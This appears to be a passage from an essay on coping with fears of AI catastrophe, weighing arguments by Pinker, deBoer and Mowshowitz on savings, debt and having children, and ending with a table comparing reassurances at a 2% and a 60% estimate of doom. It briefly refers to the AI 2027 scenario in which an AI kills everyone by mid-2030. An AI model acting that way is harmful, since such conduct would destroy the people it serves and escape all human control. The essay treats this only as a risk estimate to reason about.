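Pinker mocks *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, by noting that their most likely year was only about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the AI doesn't kill everyone until mid-2030. *AI 2027* therefore predicts that everyone will still be alive at the end of 2027, though a year without dramatic advances in AI would count against it.

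The writer Freddie deBoer tries to reassure people without relying on particular predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* quotes his argument that humans may exist for 300,000 years in total, while a lucky person lives for 100. The chance that a single extraordinary event falls within that person's lifetime would then be 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the event is equally likely to happen at any time, which is clearly wrong for dangers that depend on technology. Someone born in 1900 could have used the same calculation to conclude that nuclear weapons were unlikely to appear in their lifetime.

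### Zvi Mowshowitz's practical advice

None of these arguments would help someone who has considered them and still thinks doom is likely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, is in that position. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he still tells readers to plan for a normal future, because "Normal Life is Worth Living" even if the probability of doom is very high.

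Mowshowitz's reasons are mostly practical. The normal future may arrive, and being unprepared for it is stressful long before then. He thinks that living as though there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty. People who have made choices they can't easily reverse also find it hard to admit that they were wrong. He offers no data for these claims, though they fit ordinary experience.

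He recommends saving for retirement much as usual. Americans who need the money early can empty a retirement account for a 10% penalty plus tax, so the savings aren't necessarily lost if a catastrophe approaches. In the earlier example, if early withdrawal halved what a saver would lose in a catastrophe, saving would be the better choice up to a p(doom) of 80% instead of 67%. Early withdrawal wouldn't help if the catastrophe came without warning.

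Mowshowitz advises against running up debts in the hope of never repaying them. Someone who borrows money until 2033 has to decide what she will do if the world is still there in 2033. If she intends to repay it, she must start preparing now, so she has gained very little. He makes an exception for mortgages.

He also thinks people should still have children, since he "would much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all". This is a judgement about what makes a life worthwhile, so a couple who disagree with him can't settle the question by refining their p(doom). He wouldn't hide the danger from his own children, but sees no point in telling them that they may not grow up.

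Some of his advice is less useful. He says that anyone losing sleep over AI should work out their own view of the risk instead of relying on other people's, which is a lot to ask of someone who is tired and has no expertise in AI. His 2023 support for learning to code has also dated. Less than three years later, one of Barak's readers was telling students to avoid entry-level software jobs.

Practical advice also doesn't relieve the grief. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* stands by the tips its author gave earlier in *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, but admits that they weren't "really a full answer" to expecting the destruction of everyone you value. Some people find comfort in remembering that they were always going to die. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* quotes Matthew Gray, who has multiple sclerosis and doesn't worry much about it because he is "pretty sure the robots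 will kill me first". Such thoughts can console a person about their own death, but they offer little to a parent who had expected their children to outlive them.

### Which reassurances depend on a low estimate?

The differences are easiest to see by imagining two people, one with a p(doom) of 2% and the other with 60%.

| Reassurance | At 2% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doom is not coming (Messer) | Probably true, but too certain | Probably false |
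| You will most likely be OK (Barak's prediction) | True as far as doom is concerned | False |
| The warnings are industry hype (Tenbarge) | A reason to discount the companies' word | Helps only if the 60% relied on their word |
| Past predictions of the end failed (Bailey) | Supports a low starting point | A reason to recheck the 60%, but no refutation |
| Live as though you will be OK (Barak's working hypothesis) | Works for most daily decisions | Works for fewer, since some things can't wait |
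| Keep saving and avoid reckless debt (Mowshowitz) | Works | Usually works, but by a smaller margin |
| Everyone dies of something (Gray) | Works for one's own death | Works for one's own death |

If the father puts the chance of catastrophe at 4%, he can use any of these reassurances except Messer's certainty. If new evidence raised his estimate to 60%, he would have to give up Barak's prediction, but he could probably still leave his pension alone.
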